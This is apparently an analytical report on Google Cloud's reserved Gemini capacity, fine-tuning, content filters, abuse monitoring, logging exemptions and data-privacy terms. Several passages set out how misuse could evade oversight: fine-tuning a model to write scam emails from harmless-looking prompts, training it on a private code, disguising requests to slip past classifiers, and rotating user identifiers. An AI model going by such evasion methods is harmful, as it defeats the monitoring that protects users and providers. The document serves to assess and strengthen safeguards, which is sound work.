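Google's language can suggest that customers get their own machines. Broyde, an engineer at Google Cloud, calls Provisioned Throughput "dedicated capacity" in *Quantitatively Right-Sizing Gemini Provisioned Throughput for Your Workloads* and contrasts it with drawing from a shared pool.

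Google Cloud's *Use Provisioned Throughput* describes how Vertex AI decides whether a request uses a customer's reserved capacity. When a request arrives, Vertex AI estimates how long the answer will be and checks whether the request fits within the remaining reservation. If it fits, it counts against the reservation. If it doesn't, Vertex AI handles and bills the whole request as pay-as-you-go. Once the answer is finished, Vertex AI corrects its estimate. Customers can change this behaviour with a single line in the request. The value "dedicated" makes Vertex AI return an error instead of using pay-as-you-go, and "shared" bypasses the reservation.

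A customer can therefore start using reserved capacity without changing any code, and consecutive requests can move between the two kinds of service. This would be a strange design if reserved requests ran on separate machines. Google Cloud's *Frequently asked questions* also defines the unit of purchase as "an abstract measure of capacity", not a piece of hardware. Google Cloud doesn't say outright which machines handle reserved requests, but the customer almost certainly gets a reserved share of a common service.

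Google also offers a Single Zone version, which keeps all processing in the region the customer has paid for. According to Google Cloud's *Single Zone Provisioned Throughput*, requests beyond the reserved amount use buffer capacity in the same region. The Single Zone version guarantees the region, but not exclusive use of the machines.

A private copy of a model would be a different product from dedicated capacity. Together AI, which also runs models for customers, sells reserved throughput for standard models and separately sells reserved hardware, which it recommends for fine-tuned models. Google can offer tuned Gemini models without a private copy because the adapter is separate from the base weights.

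Running a model on the customer's own hardware removes much more of Google's control. If a company downloads Gemma and runs it itself, Google can't screen the prompts or close the account. Google also offers a version of its AI platform for Google Distributed Cloud, its product line for customers' own data centres. With Provisioned Throughput, the model stays on Google's service.

### How much capacity to buy

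Google sells capacity in generative AI scale units, or GSUs. Each unit gives a fixed number of tokens per second, which depends on the model. Some tokens count more than others, at what Google calls burndown rates. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, an input token counts as 1, an output token as 5, and an input token that Google has already stored from an earlier request as 0.1. Google Cloud's *Calculate Provisioned Throughput requirements* gives the method:

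units = (counted input tokens + counted output tokens) × requests per second ÷ tokens per second per unit

Suppose a retailer's assistant uses Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which provides 685 tokens per second per unit, and receives 20 requests a second of 2,000 counted tokens each. It needs 20 × 2,000 = 40,000 tokens per second. Dividing by 685 gives 58.4, and customers round up, so the retailer buys 59 units. Hydrogen's output tokens cost five times as much as its input tokens, so each output token probably also counts as five input tokens. A prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 200 would then make 2,000 counted tokens.

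Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists prices of about $3.70 per unit with a one-month commitment and $2.74 with a one-year commitment, but not the period each price covers. The prices are almost certainly hourly, because one unit of Hydrogen can process about 2.47 million counted tokens an hour, which would cost $3.70 at the pay-as-you-go rate of $1.50 per million.

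At these prices, the retailer's 59 units would cost about $159,000 a month. Even if it used them constantly, it would save almost nothing compared with pay-as-you-go. A one-year commitment would be 26% cheaper. Most customers are therefore paying for reliability.

### Why tuned models use capacity faster

Google Cloud began supporting reserved capacity for tuned Gemini 3 models on 22 June 2026 and made it generally available on 4 November. Both announcements refer only to models tuned with supervised fine-tuning, so the same support may not apply to models tuned with reinforcement tuning.

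Requests to these tuned models can use up a reservation faster. Google Cloud says that the burndown rate can include a premium proportional to the higher price of tuned models. A tuned Gemini 3 model costs 1.5 times as much as its base model, so each request would probably use 1.5 times as much of the reservation.

In Google's example for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a customer sends 10 requests a second, each with 1,000 text tokens and 500 audio tokens, and receives 300-token answers. This comes to 30,000 counted tokens per second. At 675 tokens per second per unit, the customer needs 45 units. With a premium of 1.5, a tuned version would use 45,000 counted tokens per second and need 67 units.

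Google doesn't explain why tuned models cost more to run. One likely reason is that Vertex AI has to load and apply each customer's adapter, which makes it harder to process many customers' requests together. Tuned Gemini 2.5 models, however, cost the same as their base models.

According to Google Cloud's *Supported models*, a base model and its tuned versions share a reservation within a project. A company that bought capacity for the base Gemini 3.8 Flash could therefore tune the model later and send the same traffic to the tuned version, although it might need more units.

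### Which protections change

| Protection | Effect of reserving capacity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | None | Inferred: the reservation is for a named version of the model |
| Configurable content filters | None | Inferred: customers send the same kind of request |
| Non-configurable filters | None | Inferred: customers send the same kind of request |
| Abuse monitoring | None | Google documents that it covers its generative AI services and gives no exception for reserved capacity |
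| Rate limits | Guaranteed throughput and priority over pay-as-you-go | Documented |

Google Cloud doesn't discuss safety training or filters in its guides to Provisioned Throughput, but it's fairly safe to infer that they stay the same. If they worked differently for reserved requests, a conversation could gain or lose a filter partway through, when the customer's traffic exceeded its reservation. Google would have good reason to warn customers about that.

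Reserved capacity may delay safety improvements, though. To use its reservation, a customer has to call a specific model version, not an alias that could point to a newer one. The customer has to request a move to a newer model, which typically takes up to 10 business days. A business with a tuned model would also have to tune the new one, so it has some reason to stay with the old version.

The evidence on monitoring is stronger. Google released Gemini 4 Neon with support for Provisioned Throughput, and the model's terms allow Google to log prompts and responses, so reserving capacity evidently doesn't prevent logging. But companies that can afford large reservations may be more likely to have a negotiated master agreement, which by default exempts them from the prompt logging that applies to most Gemini models.

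Dedicated capacity changes how rate limits work. Vertex AI gives reserved requests priority and enforces their limit as an average over a period of one second to two minutes, so a short burst can exceed it. By default, traffic beyond the reservation continues as pay-as-you-go. Customers who expect more than 30,000 requests a minute still need to ask for a higher quota, and tools such as Google Search grounding, which lets Gemini look up current information, still have their own quotas. Batch jobs can't use reserved capacity.

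These limits were never much of a safety measure, because Google bases its standard pay-as-you-go tiers on how much a customer has spent in the past 30 days, not on what the customer does with the model. The top tier starts above $50,000.

### Tuning, filters off and reserved capacity together

The most important case is a tuned model running on reserved capacity with its content filters off. Google supports each of these options and documents no rule against combining them. Among the Gemini 3 and 4 models, only the tunable Flash and Flash-Lite versions allow the combination.

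A customer can end up in this situation without bad intent. Suppose a bank tunes Gemini 3.8 Flash on polite, helpful support conversations and then reserves capacity for the launch. Different teams may have tuned the model and bought the capacity, and perhaps neither turned on the filters, which are off by default.

The reservation leaves the bank's remaining protections in place, but any weakness in them matters more because the bank can now reliably serve many more people.

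For example, 20 requests a second is about 1.7 million a day. If 1 in 10,000 of them is harmful (an invented rate), the assistant receives about 173 harmful requests a day. A model that answers 2% of these would give three or four harmful answers a day. If tuning raised the share to 20%, it would give about 35. An increase from 2% to 20% is within the range that Cao and colleagues found for some open models after harmless tuning.

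High volume could also make misuse harder to find. If Google's classifiers wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 requests, they would produce more than 1,700 false alarms a day from this one assistant. But an attacker who sends thousands of similar requests creates a pattern that is easier to detect than a few isolated questions.

### Does guaranteed volume help an attacker?

The effect of dedicated capacity depends on the harm. Volume matters a great deal for manipulation, and it is also useful for cyber attacks, where an attacker might search thousands of systems for the same flaw. It matters much less for a biological attack, since a few good answers might be enough and pay-as-you-go access could provide those.

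Still, a reservation gives an attacker only a limited advantage. Pay-as-you-go can also provide a lot of volume, at about the same price per token as a one-month reservation. It is less reliable at busy times, but someone running a propaganda campaign can usually wait a few minutes and try again. The customer also can't cancel a reservation partway through. The smallest, one unit for one week, costs about $1,200, while 59 units for a week cost about $71,000. Few attackers would want to pay that much through an account that Google can close.

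Stealing access to someone else's reservation may be a more realistic threat. Google Cloud requires the same permissions for reserved capacity as for pay-as-you-go, so a thief with a working credential for a company's project could use both. The company might notice a larger bill from pay-as-you-go use, but its bill would not change if the thief used only spare reserved capacity. It would then have to notice the extra traffic on its usage charts or in the request log that Google Cloud made generally available in October 2026. That log records token counts but not prompts or responses.

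### What Google checks before approving an order

Google Cloud's *Purchase Provisioned Throughput* describes the order process. The customer enters a name for the order, a model, a region, a number of units and a term of one week, one month, three months or one year. Customers who use the optional calculator must also estimate their traffic, such as requests per second and tokens per request. The customer then reads the terms and types CONFIRM. The process does not require the customer to say what the model is for, whether it is tuned or whether its filters are on.

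A new order then has the status "Pending review", which Google explains as waiting for "capacity review and approval". Approval takes a few minutes to a few weeks, depending on the size of the order and the available capacity. An order approved within minutes has probably not had a careful human review of its purpose.

Google Cloud can decline an order for "potentially suspicious activity" as well as for lack of capacity, according to its explanations of the more detailed order statuses it introduced on 10 November 2026. It can also terminate an active order for suspicious activity or a policy violation. Google doesn't define suspicious activity, which could mean payment fraud, a history of abuse or harmful prompts. Account representatives may ask more questions, particularly about Single Zone orders, which customers can't place online, but Google doesn't document this.

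Asking customers about their intended use would have limited value. An attacker could lie, and an honest answer could soon be out of date, because a customer can start sending requests to a tuned model without placing a new order, or move an order to another project in the same organisation within about 15 minutes. But a question about tuning and filters would take Google little effort and might prompt a bank to check settings it had never looked at. Google already limits its specialised cyber models to approved customers, and one of these models, Gemini 4 Neon for cyber, runs on reserved capacity. Google could use a similar approval process for very large orders that will serve tuned models.

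## Abuse monitoring and approval for restricted models

Google can monitor and close a customer's account even if the customer has tuned Gemini, left the filters off and reserved capacity, though it often monitors its largest customers the least. Google also restricts its most permissive cyber models to accounts it has approved. Fine-tuning doesn't disable either safeguard, because neither is part of the model.

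### From a flagged prompt to a suspended account

Google Cloud added a section called "Generative AI Safety and Abuse" to its terms of service on 17 October 2024, according to its summary of contract changes. Google Cloud's guide to abuse monitoring explains how it works for most Gemini models.

Suppose someone asks a bank's public assistant for help forging identity documents. Google's automated classifiers look for signs of abuse. If they detect something that needs investigation, Google may log the prompts, but only to examine whether the bank has broken Google's use policies. Google can keep them for up to 90 days, in the region the bank has chosen. Authorised Google employees may read the flagged prompts and ask the bank to explain. The bank could then block the user or tighten the assistant's instructions. If the bank does nothing, or if the abuse is severe or keeps happening, Google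 may suspend or end the bank's access.

A suspension can also cover other Google Cloud services, which the bank may use to run its website and databases. The bank therefore has a strong reason to answer, though Google may hesitate to impose such a severe penalty on a large customer. Google sets no deadlines for these steps in the guide. It also doesn't say how many customers it has contacted or suspended, so readers can't tell from the guide how often monitoring leads to action.

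For most Gemini models, Google logs prompts but not answers. A prompt usually shows what a user wanted, which is enough to catch someone asking for a forged passport. Prompts alone are much less useful for finding a tuned model that gives reckless answers to innocent questions.

Google doesn't explain in the current guide what the classifiers look for. In August 2026, Google Cloud still referred readers to its page on safety filters for technical details, which suggests that monitoring uses similar classifiers. If so, an attacker who disguises a request well enough to score low on the dangerous-content filter might escape monitoring too.

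Google's Access Transparency service covers the logs, which gives customers some protection against misuse by showing them when Google employees have accessed their content. But Google doesn't encrypt the logs with customer-managed keys, so a customer can't make them unreadable by destroying a key.

For abuse monitoring, Google keeps more data from the simpler Gemini Developer API than from Vertex AI. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, it retains the Developer API's prompts, their context and the model's answers for 55 days to detect violations. This may include harmless conversations, whereas Vertex AI's abuse monitoring stores data only if a classifier flags it.

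### Who is exempt

Google logs flagged prompts only from customers on its standard online terms. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a contract that large organisations typically negotiate, are exempt by default. They include some public bodies, since the agreement has a public-sector version for sales through resellers and distributors.

Smaller customers used to have more ways to avoid logging. A September 2025 version of Google Cloud's *abuse monitoring* guide also exempted customers who paid by invoice. In August 2026, any customer could still request an exception by form, and Google would not store prompts from approved accounts. The November guide mentions neither option for Gemini. A small clinic may now have to negotiate a Master Agreement to avoid logging, though a large hospital group that already has one doesn't need to do anything.

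The exemption depends on the type of contract. Google doesn't say that it considers what the customer uses Gemini for, whether the customer has tuned it or whether the filters are on.

### What zero data retention requires

Some customers want zero data retention, under which Google keeps no prompts or responses after processing them. An exemption from abuse logging isn't enough, because other features also store data. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists them, including:

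| Feature | What Google stores | How a customer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Caching, on by default | Inputs, outputs and data computed from them, for up to 24 hours | Turn off caching for the project |
| Interactions API | Prompts, responses and the state of the conversation, by default | Set "store" to false in each request |
| Grounding with Google Search | Queries based on users' prompts, for up to 3 days | Use Web Grounding for Enterprise instead |
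| Grounding with Google Maps | Prompts, context and answers, for 30 days | Don't use the feature |
| Session resumption in the Live API, off by default | Text, audio, video and answers, for up to 24 hours | Leave the feature off |

A company could easily have a Master Agreement and still miss one of these settings. Even then, the stored data wouldn't necessarily help Google find abuse, because Google says it uses cached data only to serve the customer's own requests faster.

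### Three levels of monitoring

Google has two stricter forms of monitoring for particular models, one for "Google Frontier Models" and one for "Advanced AI", a label it currently applies only to other companies' models on its platform.

| | Most Gemini models | Google Frontier Models | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | All the Gemini models that customers can tune, and most others | Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna; some other Claude models when used for approved cyber work |
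| What Google logs | Flagged prompts | Prompts and responses | All prompts and responses |
| Maximum retention | 90 days | 30 days, inside the customer's environment | 30 days |
| Human review | Yes, for customers on online terms | Flagged prompts only, for customers on online terms | Yes, when necessary |
| Zero data retention | Possible with a Master Agreement and the right settings | Google says its logging is compatible for customers with a Master Agreement | Only for some models, in projects the model's developer approves |

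Google introduced the Frontier Models level between August and November 2026. Argon's cyber version is the only model on the list, but the list may be incomplete, because the terms for Gemini 4 Neon also allow Google to log prompts and responses.

Google can keep logs for 30 days and still describe the arrangement as meeting zero data retention standards because the logs stay inside the customer's environment. In its service terms, Google Cloud promises not to store prompts outside the customer's account for longer than it needs to produce an answer, unless the customer permits it, and it makes a similar promise about the answers. "Zero data retention" here therefore doesn't mean that no record exists.

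Google analyses these logs automatically, partly by turning them into "anonymized shingles". In computing, shingles are short, overlapping pieces of text that help a program find similar documents. Google doesn't describe its own method, but a common one uses this formula:

similarity = shingles that both texts share ÷ different shingles in the two texts combined

For example, "find flaws in this login page" contains four three-word shingles, including "find flaws in" and "flaws in this". "Find flaws in this payment page" also contains four. The prompts share two shingles and have six distinct shingles in total, so their similarity is 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33. A program could use such scores to find hundreds of nearly identical attack prompts without anyone reading them. It would be less likely to detect a single dangerous request written in unusual words.

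Google Cloud treats ordinary models from other companies less strictly than Advanced AI. Its *security controls* page lists prompt logging as off by default for partner and open models.

### The Advanced AI Safety Addendum

Before a company can use an Advanced AI model, it must accept Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, a supplement to its main contract. Under the addendum, the company instructs Google to store its prompts and the model's answers outside the company's account for up to 30 days. Google may review them with automated tools or, where necessary, have authorised employees read them. Google may use the data only to ensure that customers use the models safely and follow the rules.

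The instruction applies "regardless of any previous elections or permissions", so a bank can't rely on its Master Agreement to avoid the logging, although Google can agree to an exception in writing. Once a customer has accepted the terms, Google must give 30 days' notice before it adds the Advanced AI label to a generally available feature.

The addendum must be accepted once for each project, through the web console. Whoever accepts it needs a permission that the platform's administrator role includes, and must confirm that they have authority to bind the organisation. An engineer at a hospital who wants to try a new model could therefore commit the hospital to having its prompts stored and reviewed, perhaps without asking its lawyers. Google advises companies to restrict the permission or block the models.

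Google has changed these terms. The version dated 27 May 2026 let Google Cloud keep the data for up to 60 days and did not mention written exceptions. By the end of July, Google had cut the limit to 30 days and added the exceptions. The list of models included only Anthropic's in August, but by November it also included OpenAI's.

Google says that it and the companies that develop these models both use automated tools to investigate abuse. Customers of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 must agree to share their data with Anthropic. For OpenAI's flagship models, a customer can ask its Google account team for zero data retention, but OpenAI decides whether to approve the project. If OpenAI approves it, Google stops the 30-day logging and the customer no longer has to accept the addendum.

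European customers should check where Google stores the logs. The abuse monitoring guide says Google stores them in the customer's chosen region, but the zero data retention guide says logs for OpenAI's flagship models stay in the United States.

No Gemini model has the Advanced AI label, so the addendum doesn't affect a bank that uses only Gemini. But it shows that Google can require logging for a particular model, even from customers whose contracts would normally exempt them.

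### Tracing abuse to one user

Many businesses serve thousands of users through a single Google Cloud project. If one person asks a travel company's assistant for malware, Google can see that the request came from the company but not which user sent it, and suspending the project would cut off every user.

In *Feature request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer describes this problem in an app that lets people talk to Gemini by voice. One abusive user could put the company's API key at risk, and the company couldn't realistically check each spoken sentence before it reached Google. The developer asked for a way to identify individual users, which OpenAI and Anthropic already offered.

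Google Cloud made a "safety identifier" generally available on 11 November 2026. Releasebot's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements, describes it as a feature for resellers and apps that serve many customers. The business adds an anonymous user ID to each request. If Google finds that most violations come from one ID, it can tell the business, which can look up the user and close that account. OpenAI's *Safety checks* guide recommends creating a similar ID by hashing an email address or username, which produces the same code each time without revealing the original.

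The identifier works with standard Gemini calls and with Veo, Google's video model. The announcement doesn't mention the Live API, so the identifier may not help the developer with the voice app.

Giving each user an ID is a sensible way to avoid punishing innocent users, but it depends on the business being honest. A company that is misusing Gemini could attach a new ID to every request, making its activity look like that of thousands of users. An abusive user could also get a new ID by opening another account, unless the business checks who its users are.

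If a reseller supplies Advanced AI to customers who aren't on Google's online terms, its contracts with those customers must impose equivalent obligations and let Google enforce them directly.

### The Fairwind Program

Google checks customers before granting them access to some models. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced the Fairwind Program on 2 September. The program gives governments and trusted organisations early access to Google's most advanced tools for finding and fixing software flaws. Google gives priority to government and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power networks, and major technology platforms. The program had more than 650 partners at launch.

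The first model in the program was Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Google has since added cyber versions of Gemini 4, which have "cyber-permissive" in their technical names. Carbon's cyber version, for example, became "generally available" on 10 November, which means that Google considers it finished, but only customers on the Fairwind allowlist can use it.

Google doesn't list exactly which safeguards it loosens. The name and the "guardrail-free" access that Kovacs reported for Argon suggest that these models refuse or block much less security work. That makes sense for defenders. A hospital's security team, for example, may need a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious, but the same attack would be very useful to a criminal. Nothing indicates that Google has also removed protections against other dangers, such as biological weapons.

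Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page sets out the checks that apply instead:

- **Before access:** Google examines an applicant's security history and its record of ethical conduct. Even then, only some Fairwind partners get the cyber models.
- **Permitted work:** Partners may carry out tasks such as authorised attack simulations, reverse engineering and malware analysis, for defence or academic research.
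- **Staff:** Only internal cybersecurity, incident response and penetration testing teams may use the models. Each person must log in individually, with a form of authentication that resists phishing.
- **Oversight:** The partner must track its employees' access and use, and it may not share or resell the model.

These checks should keep out most criminals. They are less effective against a dishonest employee on an approved security team, because that employee's own organisation does much of the oversight. Google doesn't say how often it audits partners' records.

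Google's own monitoring also has a significant gap. Fairwind partners include governments and large companies, many of which probably have Master Agreements. Google may run automated checks on these partners' use of Argon's cyber version, but its Frontier Models terms don't give it the right to have employees read their logs. If the checks found a suspicious pattern, Google would presumably have to ask the partner to investigate its own use. Google has more power to review a bank's conversations with Claude Fable than a Fairwind partner's use of a Gemini model that Google has made more permissive.

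### Permission from Google or a setting

Customers who want a cyber-permissive model have to persuade Google that they can be trusted. They can turn off the dangerous-content filter without giving a reason, by changing one line in a request. On recent models, the filter is already off.

Google treats restricted models and adjustable filters differently, which is mostly reasonable. Loosening a highly capable model's restrictions on cyber attacks could do much more damage than switching off a filter, and vetting every game studio that wants violent dialogue would waste both Google's time and the studios'.

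It is harder to justify treating fine-tuning as a mere setting. A tuned model, like a cyber-permissive one, may answer requests that the ordinary version refuses, but customers can tune a model without a background check. A security firm that Google rejected for Fairwind could still tune the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash on its own examples. The result would probably be much weaker than Google's cyber models, but the firm could get a model that refuses less without Google first deciding whether to trust it with one.

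### A tuned model with an exempt owner

Abuse monitoring is hardest when the owner of a tuned model is exempt from logging. For example, an employee at an insurance company with a Master Agreement could secretly tune Gemini 3.8 Flash to write convincing scam emails. The prompts might look like ordinary requests for policy renewal reminders, because the model has learned to add the deception.

Google's non-configurable filters probably wouldn't stop the emails, since they mainly cover other content. The automated classifiers might detect something, but it isn't clear that Google runs them for the insurance company. In its guide, Google limits the customers "in scope" to those on its online terms, which could exclude the company from the whole process. But Google then describes this exclusion as an exemption from prompt logging, which suggests that the classifiers still run.

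Even if a classifier flagged the prompt, Google couldn't store it for an employee to read later. Google could ask the insurance company to check its own records, but Vertex AI's request-response logging, which saves a copy for the customer, is off by default. If the company had never turned it on and kept no records elsewhere, neither it nor Google would have a record of the prompt.

Google would still have to count tokens for billing, so it could notice a sudden increase in use. A safety identifier might also help, because it is a label and the service terms exclude data labels from "Customer Data". Google could perhaps record, without keeping any prompts, that one user had triggered 50 alarms, though it doesn't say that it does this. It could also learn of the scam from victims or the police, but only after the harm had begun.

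If the company were on the online terms, Google could log flagged prompts, but the prompts in this example look harmless, and Google wouldn't log the emails that reveal the scam. A more skilled attacker could train the model to understand a private code, so that neither prompts nor answers looked suspicious. Monitoring can catch some misuse of a tuned model, particularly when the requests are openly harmful, but it can't make up for a model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

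### Privacy and safety

There are strong reasons to exempt some customers from logging. Prompts can contain medical records, legal advice or merger plans, and logging creates an extra copy that a thief could steal or a court could demand. Classifiers also make mistakes, and at a large bank even a low error rate could expose many innocent people's messages to strangers. Some organisations might not be able to use Gemini if Google's employees could read their prompts.

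Google also knows more about a company that has negotiated a contract than about someone who signed up online with a credit card. A large company has a reputation to lose and can discipline its employees.

But Google learns little from a negotiated contract about the people who use the model. A major retailer's assistant may be open to anyone, and a criminal who steals the retailer's credentials also gets its exemption. A large company can also accidentally weaken a model's refusals as easily as a small one can. The exemption would be easier to defend if Google limited it to models whose safety training was intact, or asked customers to show that they had tested their tuned versions.

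The system for Google Frontier Models offers a reasonable compromise. Google already uses it for a model that it has made more permissive itself, but not for models that its customers have tuned. It could keep logs of a tuned model's prompts and answers inside the customer's environment for 30 days and analyse them automatically. If the analysis found a serious problem, the customer would have the records it needed to investigate, without giving Google's employees a general right to read them. This would help an honest insurance company find a dishonest employee, though it wouldn't stop a company determined to hide its own misuse. It would also cover the model's answers, where the damage from fine-tuning is most likely to show.

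## What Google promises about customer data and tuned models

When a bank tunes Gemini on its support conversations, it gives Google private information, and the finished adapter may memorise some of it. Google makes four promises to customers in this position:

- It won't train its models on their data without permission.
- It won't let anyone else use their tuned models.
- It will keep their data in a location they choose.
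- It will limit and record its employees' access to the data.

These are separate promises, each with its own exceptions, though a customer could easily mistake them for one general promise of privacy. Google Cloud makes the promises about training, tuned models and location in its Service Specific Terms, which are part of every customer's contract. The limits on employees' access are in Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, which covers privacy and security.

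| Promise | Where Google makes it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| No training on customer data | Service terms, section 18 | The customer permits or instructs it |
| Only the customer uses its tuned model | Service terms, section 15 | The wording is unclear for adapters |
| Data stay in a chosen location | Service terms, sections 1 and 16 | Preview features and the global endpoint |
| Limited, recorded staff access | Data processing addendum, section 7 and Appendix 2 | Access needed to provide, secure or monitor the service; preview features |

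### Training on customer data

In August 2023, Google Cloud added a promise to its service terms not to use customer data "to train or fine-tune any AI/ML models" without the customer's prior permission or instruction. So without that permission or instruction, Google can't use the bank's conversations to train the next Gemini or even a small safety classifier. Gemini's answers also count as customer data, so the restriction covers what the bank's assistant writes. Google Cloud applies the restriction to preview models too.

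When the bank submits a tuning job, it instructs Google to train only the bank's own adapter. The restriction on training doesn't stop Google from storing or examining data for other reasons, such as fixing faults in its search feature.

The names customers give to projects and other resources don't count as customer data, so a hospital that put a patient's name in the title of a tuning project would lose the protection for that name. Google warns customers not to do this.

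### Exclusive use of a tuned model

The service terms give the customer "sole access to use" a Google model that the customer has modified. Neither Google nor an unauthorised third party may access or use the model, even after the contract ends. Google keeps all intellectual property rights in its models, including modified ones, so the customer has something closer to an exclusive right of use than to full ownership.

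It is slightly unclear how this applies to Gemini. Google defines a "Modified Google Model" as a Google model that a customer changes with the customer's data, for example by fine-tuning, and a "Customer Adapter Model" as an adapter that a customer creates with that data. A tuned Gemini seems to fit both definitions, but the ban on access by Google mentions only modified models and another category that doesn't include adapters.

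Google would have a weak argument that the ban doesn't cover an adapter that leaves the base model unchanged, since the definition of a modified model explicitly includes fine-tuning. Until 29 May 2026, Google called this category "Fine-Tuned Google Model". Google Cloud's technical paper on tuning, *Adaptation of Large Foundation Models* (2023), also promised customers sole access to use their adapters.

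### Where the data stay

For services on Google's data residency list, a customer can choose a region for stored data. Google may still copy the data to another region in the same country for purposes such as backup, debugging or security. A bank that chooses Frankfurt should therefore expect its data to stay in Germany, but not necessarily in Frankfurt.

Google makes a separate promise about where its AI services process data. Customers can limit both storage and processing to a multi-region, a group of regions such as those in the European Union. This is less precise than a guarantee of a single city, but unlike a promise about storage alone, it covers where Gemini processes prompts.

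A customer can lose these protections by using Vertex AI's global endpoint, an address that sends each request to wherever Google has capacity. Google Cloud warns that any region may then handle the request and its cached data. If no location commitment applies, Google may process customer data in any country where it or its subcontractors have facilities.

### Who at Google can see the data

Google promises to let employees, contractors and subcontractors access customer data "only as strictly necessary to comply with Instructions". The addendum defines the customer's instructions to include letting Google "provide, secure, and monitor" its services. An engineer could therefore be allowed to open the bank's files to fix a failed tuning job, but not out of curiosity.

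Google employees need approval to see customer data, and the company logs access to its systems. Google's Access Transparency service lets the bank see some of this activity. Outside auditors check Google's security controls at least once a year, and customers can read the reports. A customer can conduct its own audit if privacy law requires Google to allow one, though Google may charge for it.

Deletion takes time. If the bank deletes its tuning data, Google may take up to 180 days to remove it from its systems.

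### Preview features

Google's promises are much weaker for features in preview. By default, neither the location commitments nor the data processing addendum, which contains the limits on staff access, applies to them. Google advises customers not to use preview features for personal data.

This matters for tuning because reinforcement tuning of Gemini 3 models is still in preview. A bank that used real customers' questions as training prompts would go against Google's advice, unless Google's documentation made an exception. Supervised tuning of the same models is generally available, so that advice doesn't apply to it. In May 2026, Google clarified that using one preview component within a finished service doesn't cancel Google's unrelated commitments for that service.

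### How Google keeps adapters apart

Google's 2023 paper describes how this isolation worked when Vertex AI first offered adapter tuning. Some details have probably changed since, but the basic design still fits what Google says about Gemini.

For each customer project, Google creates a separate tenant project, an area of Google's cloud for that customer's work. When the bank starts a tuning job, machines in the tenant project load the frozen base model and the bank's examples. They train the adapter and save it in storage that belongs only to the bank. Google deletes temporary checkpoints within 30 days.

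When someone sends the bank's assistant a question, Vertex AI fetches the bank's adapter and sends it to the shared base model with the question. The base model uses the adapter for that request only, so the bank's tuning can't affect a retailer's request.

Google stores many customers' data on the same servers and isolates it "logically", meaning that software keeps it separate. It also keeps each project's cached data separate and never uses it to answer another project's requests.

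Customers can add a network perimeter with VPC Service Controls. The bank could use it to make its tuned model reachable only from its approved network, making it harder for a thief with a stolen password to use the model from elsewhere. The perimeter doesn't keep Google out, since Google runs the service inside it. Google Cloud also warns that some generative AI features don't support all of the platform's security controls.

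Much of the risk to tuning data comes from within the customer's own organisation. Even if Google isolates a tuned adapter perfectly, the dataset used to train it is exposed if every employee can open it. In a paper on its Secure AI Framework, Google Cloud (2025) suggests that customers consider access controls for the storage that holds their training data.

### What a customer's own key protects

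Google encrypts stored data by default with keys that it manages. A customer that wants more control can use customer-managed encryption keys, which Google Cloud's *CMEK* explains. The customer then decides where to keep the key, who may use it and when to disable it, and can store it outside Google's systems.

The key protects files in storage, so someone who stole a disk containing the bank's encrypted model files couldn't read them without it. To run the model, the bank has to let Google's software use the key. The software then decrypts the model and loads it into memory. Google Cloud states that the key doesn't cover data in memory, so it doesn't protect the running model.

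A customer-managed key is therefore more useful for shutting down a model than for hiding a working one from Google. If the bank disables the key, Vertex AI takes the model out of service. This would be valuable in an emergency, but an employee who disabled the key by mistake could also shut down the bank's assistant.

Customers' own encryption keys may not fully cover tuned Gemini models. Google promised in 2023 that customers could use their own keys for stored adapters. Its current guide covers stored models in general, but for generative AI tuning jobs it lists support only for image generation and two older language models, BERT and T5. It also excludes tuning on TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. A bank that needs its own key should ask Google exactly which files the key will encrypt.

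Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect data during processing, which storage keys don't do. SC Media reported that Google included it in the version of Gemini for customers' own data centres.

### Security flaws that researchers found

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has repeatedly tested how well Vertex AI protects models and data. Its report *ModeLeak*, published in November 2024, describes how an attacker could copy a company's tuned models and adapters if an employee unknowingly deployed a malicious model from a public collection. The Hacker News (2024) reported that a second flaw let the researchers reach every data service in a project. Google fixed both flaws, according to SC Media.

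Unit 42 warned that a thief could use stolen adapters to copy a company's tuning and learn sensitive information from it. A Gemini adapter would be less useful to a thief than one for an open model, because the thief wouldn't have the Gemini weights it works with. But the adapter might still reveal traces of the training data.

In 2026, Unit 42 showed that an attacker could use an AI agent on Vertex AI to attack the rest of the customer's Google Cloud environment. The agent ran under a default account with more access than it needed. Security Point Break (2026) reported that Google responded by explaining its accounts and permissions more clearly and recommending that customers replace the default account with one that has only the necessary permissions. Customers must therefore do much of the work themselves, and those who never read the new guidance may keep the old settings.

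Unit 42 also found a flaw in some versions of the Python toolkit for Vertex AI. An outsider could intercept a model that a customer was uploading and replace it with a malicious one. This flaw is more worrying in one respect, because the attacker didn't need access to the customer's project. However, Google creates Gemini adapters on its own platform, so they probably don't go through this upload process. Companies that upload their own models should check that their version of the toolkit isn't vulnerable.

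The 2024 flaws and the agent attack exposed data within one customer's environment. They show that software can allow access that a contract forbids, particularly when default permissions are too broad. They are not evidence that Google trained on customer data or let one company use another's adapter.

### Does isolation prevent safety checks?

The same promises that protect the bank may also make it harder for Google to find out whether tuning has weakened Gemini's refusals. The argument has three premises:

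1. Google may not read the bank's tuning data.
2. Google may not test the bank's adapter.
3. Google can't tell whether the safeguards survived without doing one of these things.

If all three are true, Google can't know whether the tuned model is still safe. But Google's terms support only part of this argument.

Google's employees can't browse the bank's examples freely, but software has to read every example to train the adapter. The training restriction doesn't prevent Google from also running an existing safety classifier on the examples, as long as it doesn't use them to train the classifier. The instruction to "secure, and monitor" the services gives Google a reasonable basis for running the classifier.

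Google's specific rules on abuse are less clear about tuning files, because Google Cloud describes its abuse monitoring in terms of prompts. A tuning example contains a prompt, but the bank isn't asking Gemini to answer it in the usual way. Google could clear this up by mentioning tuning data in the description. The premise therefore mostly holds for people, but it is mostly false for software.

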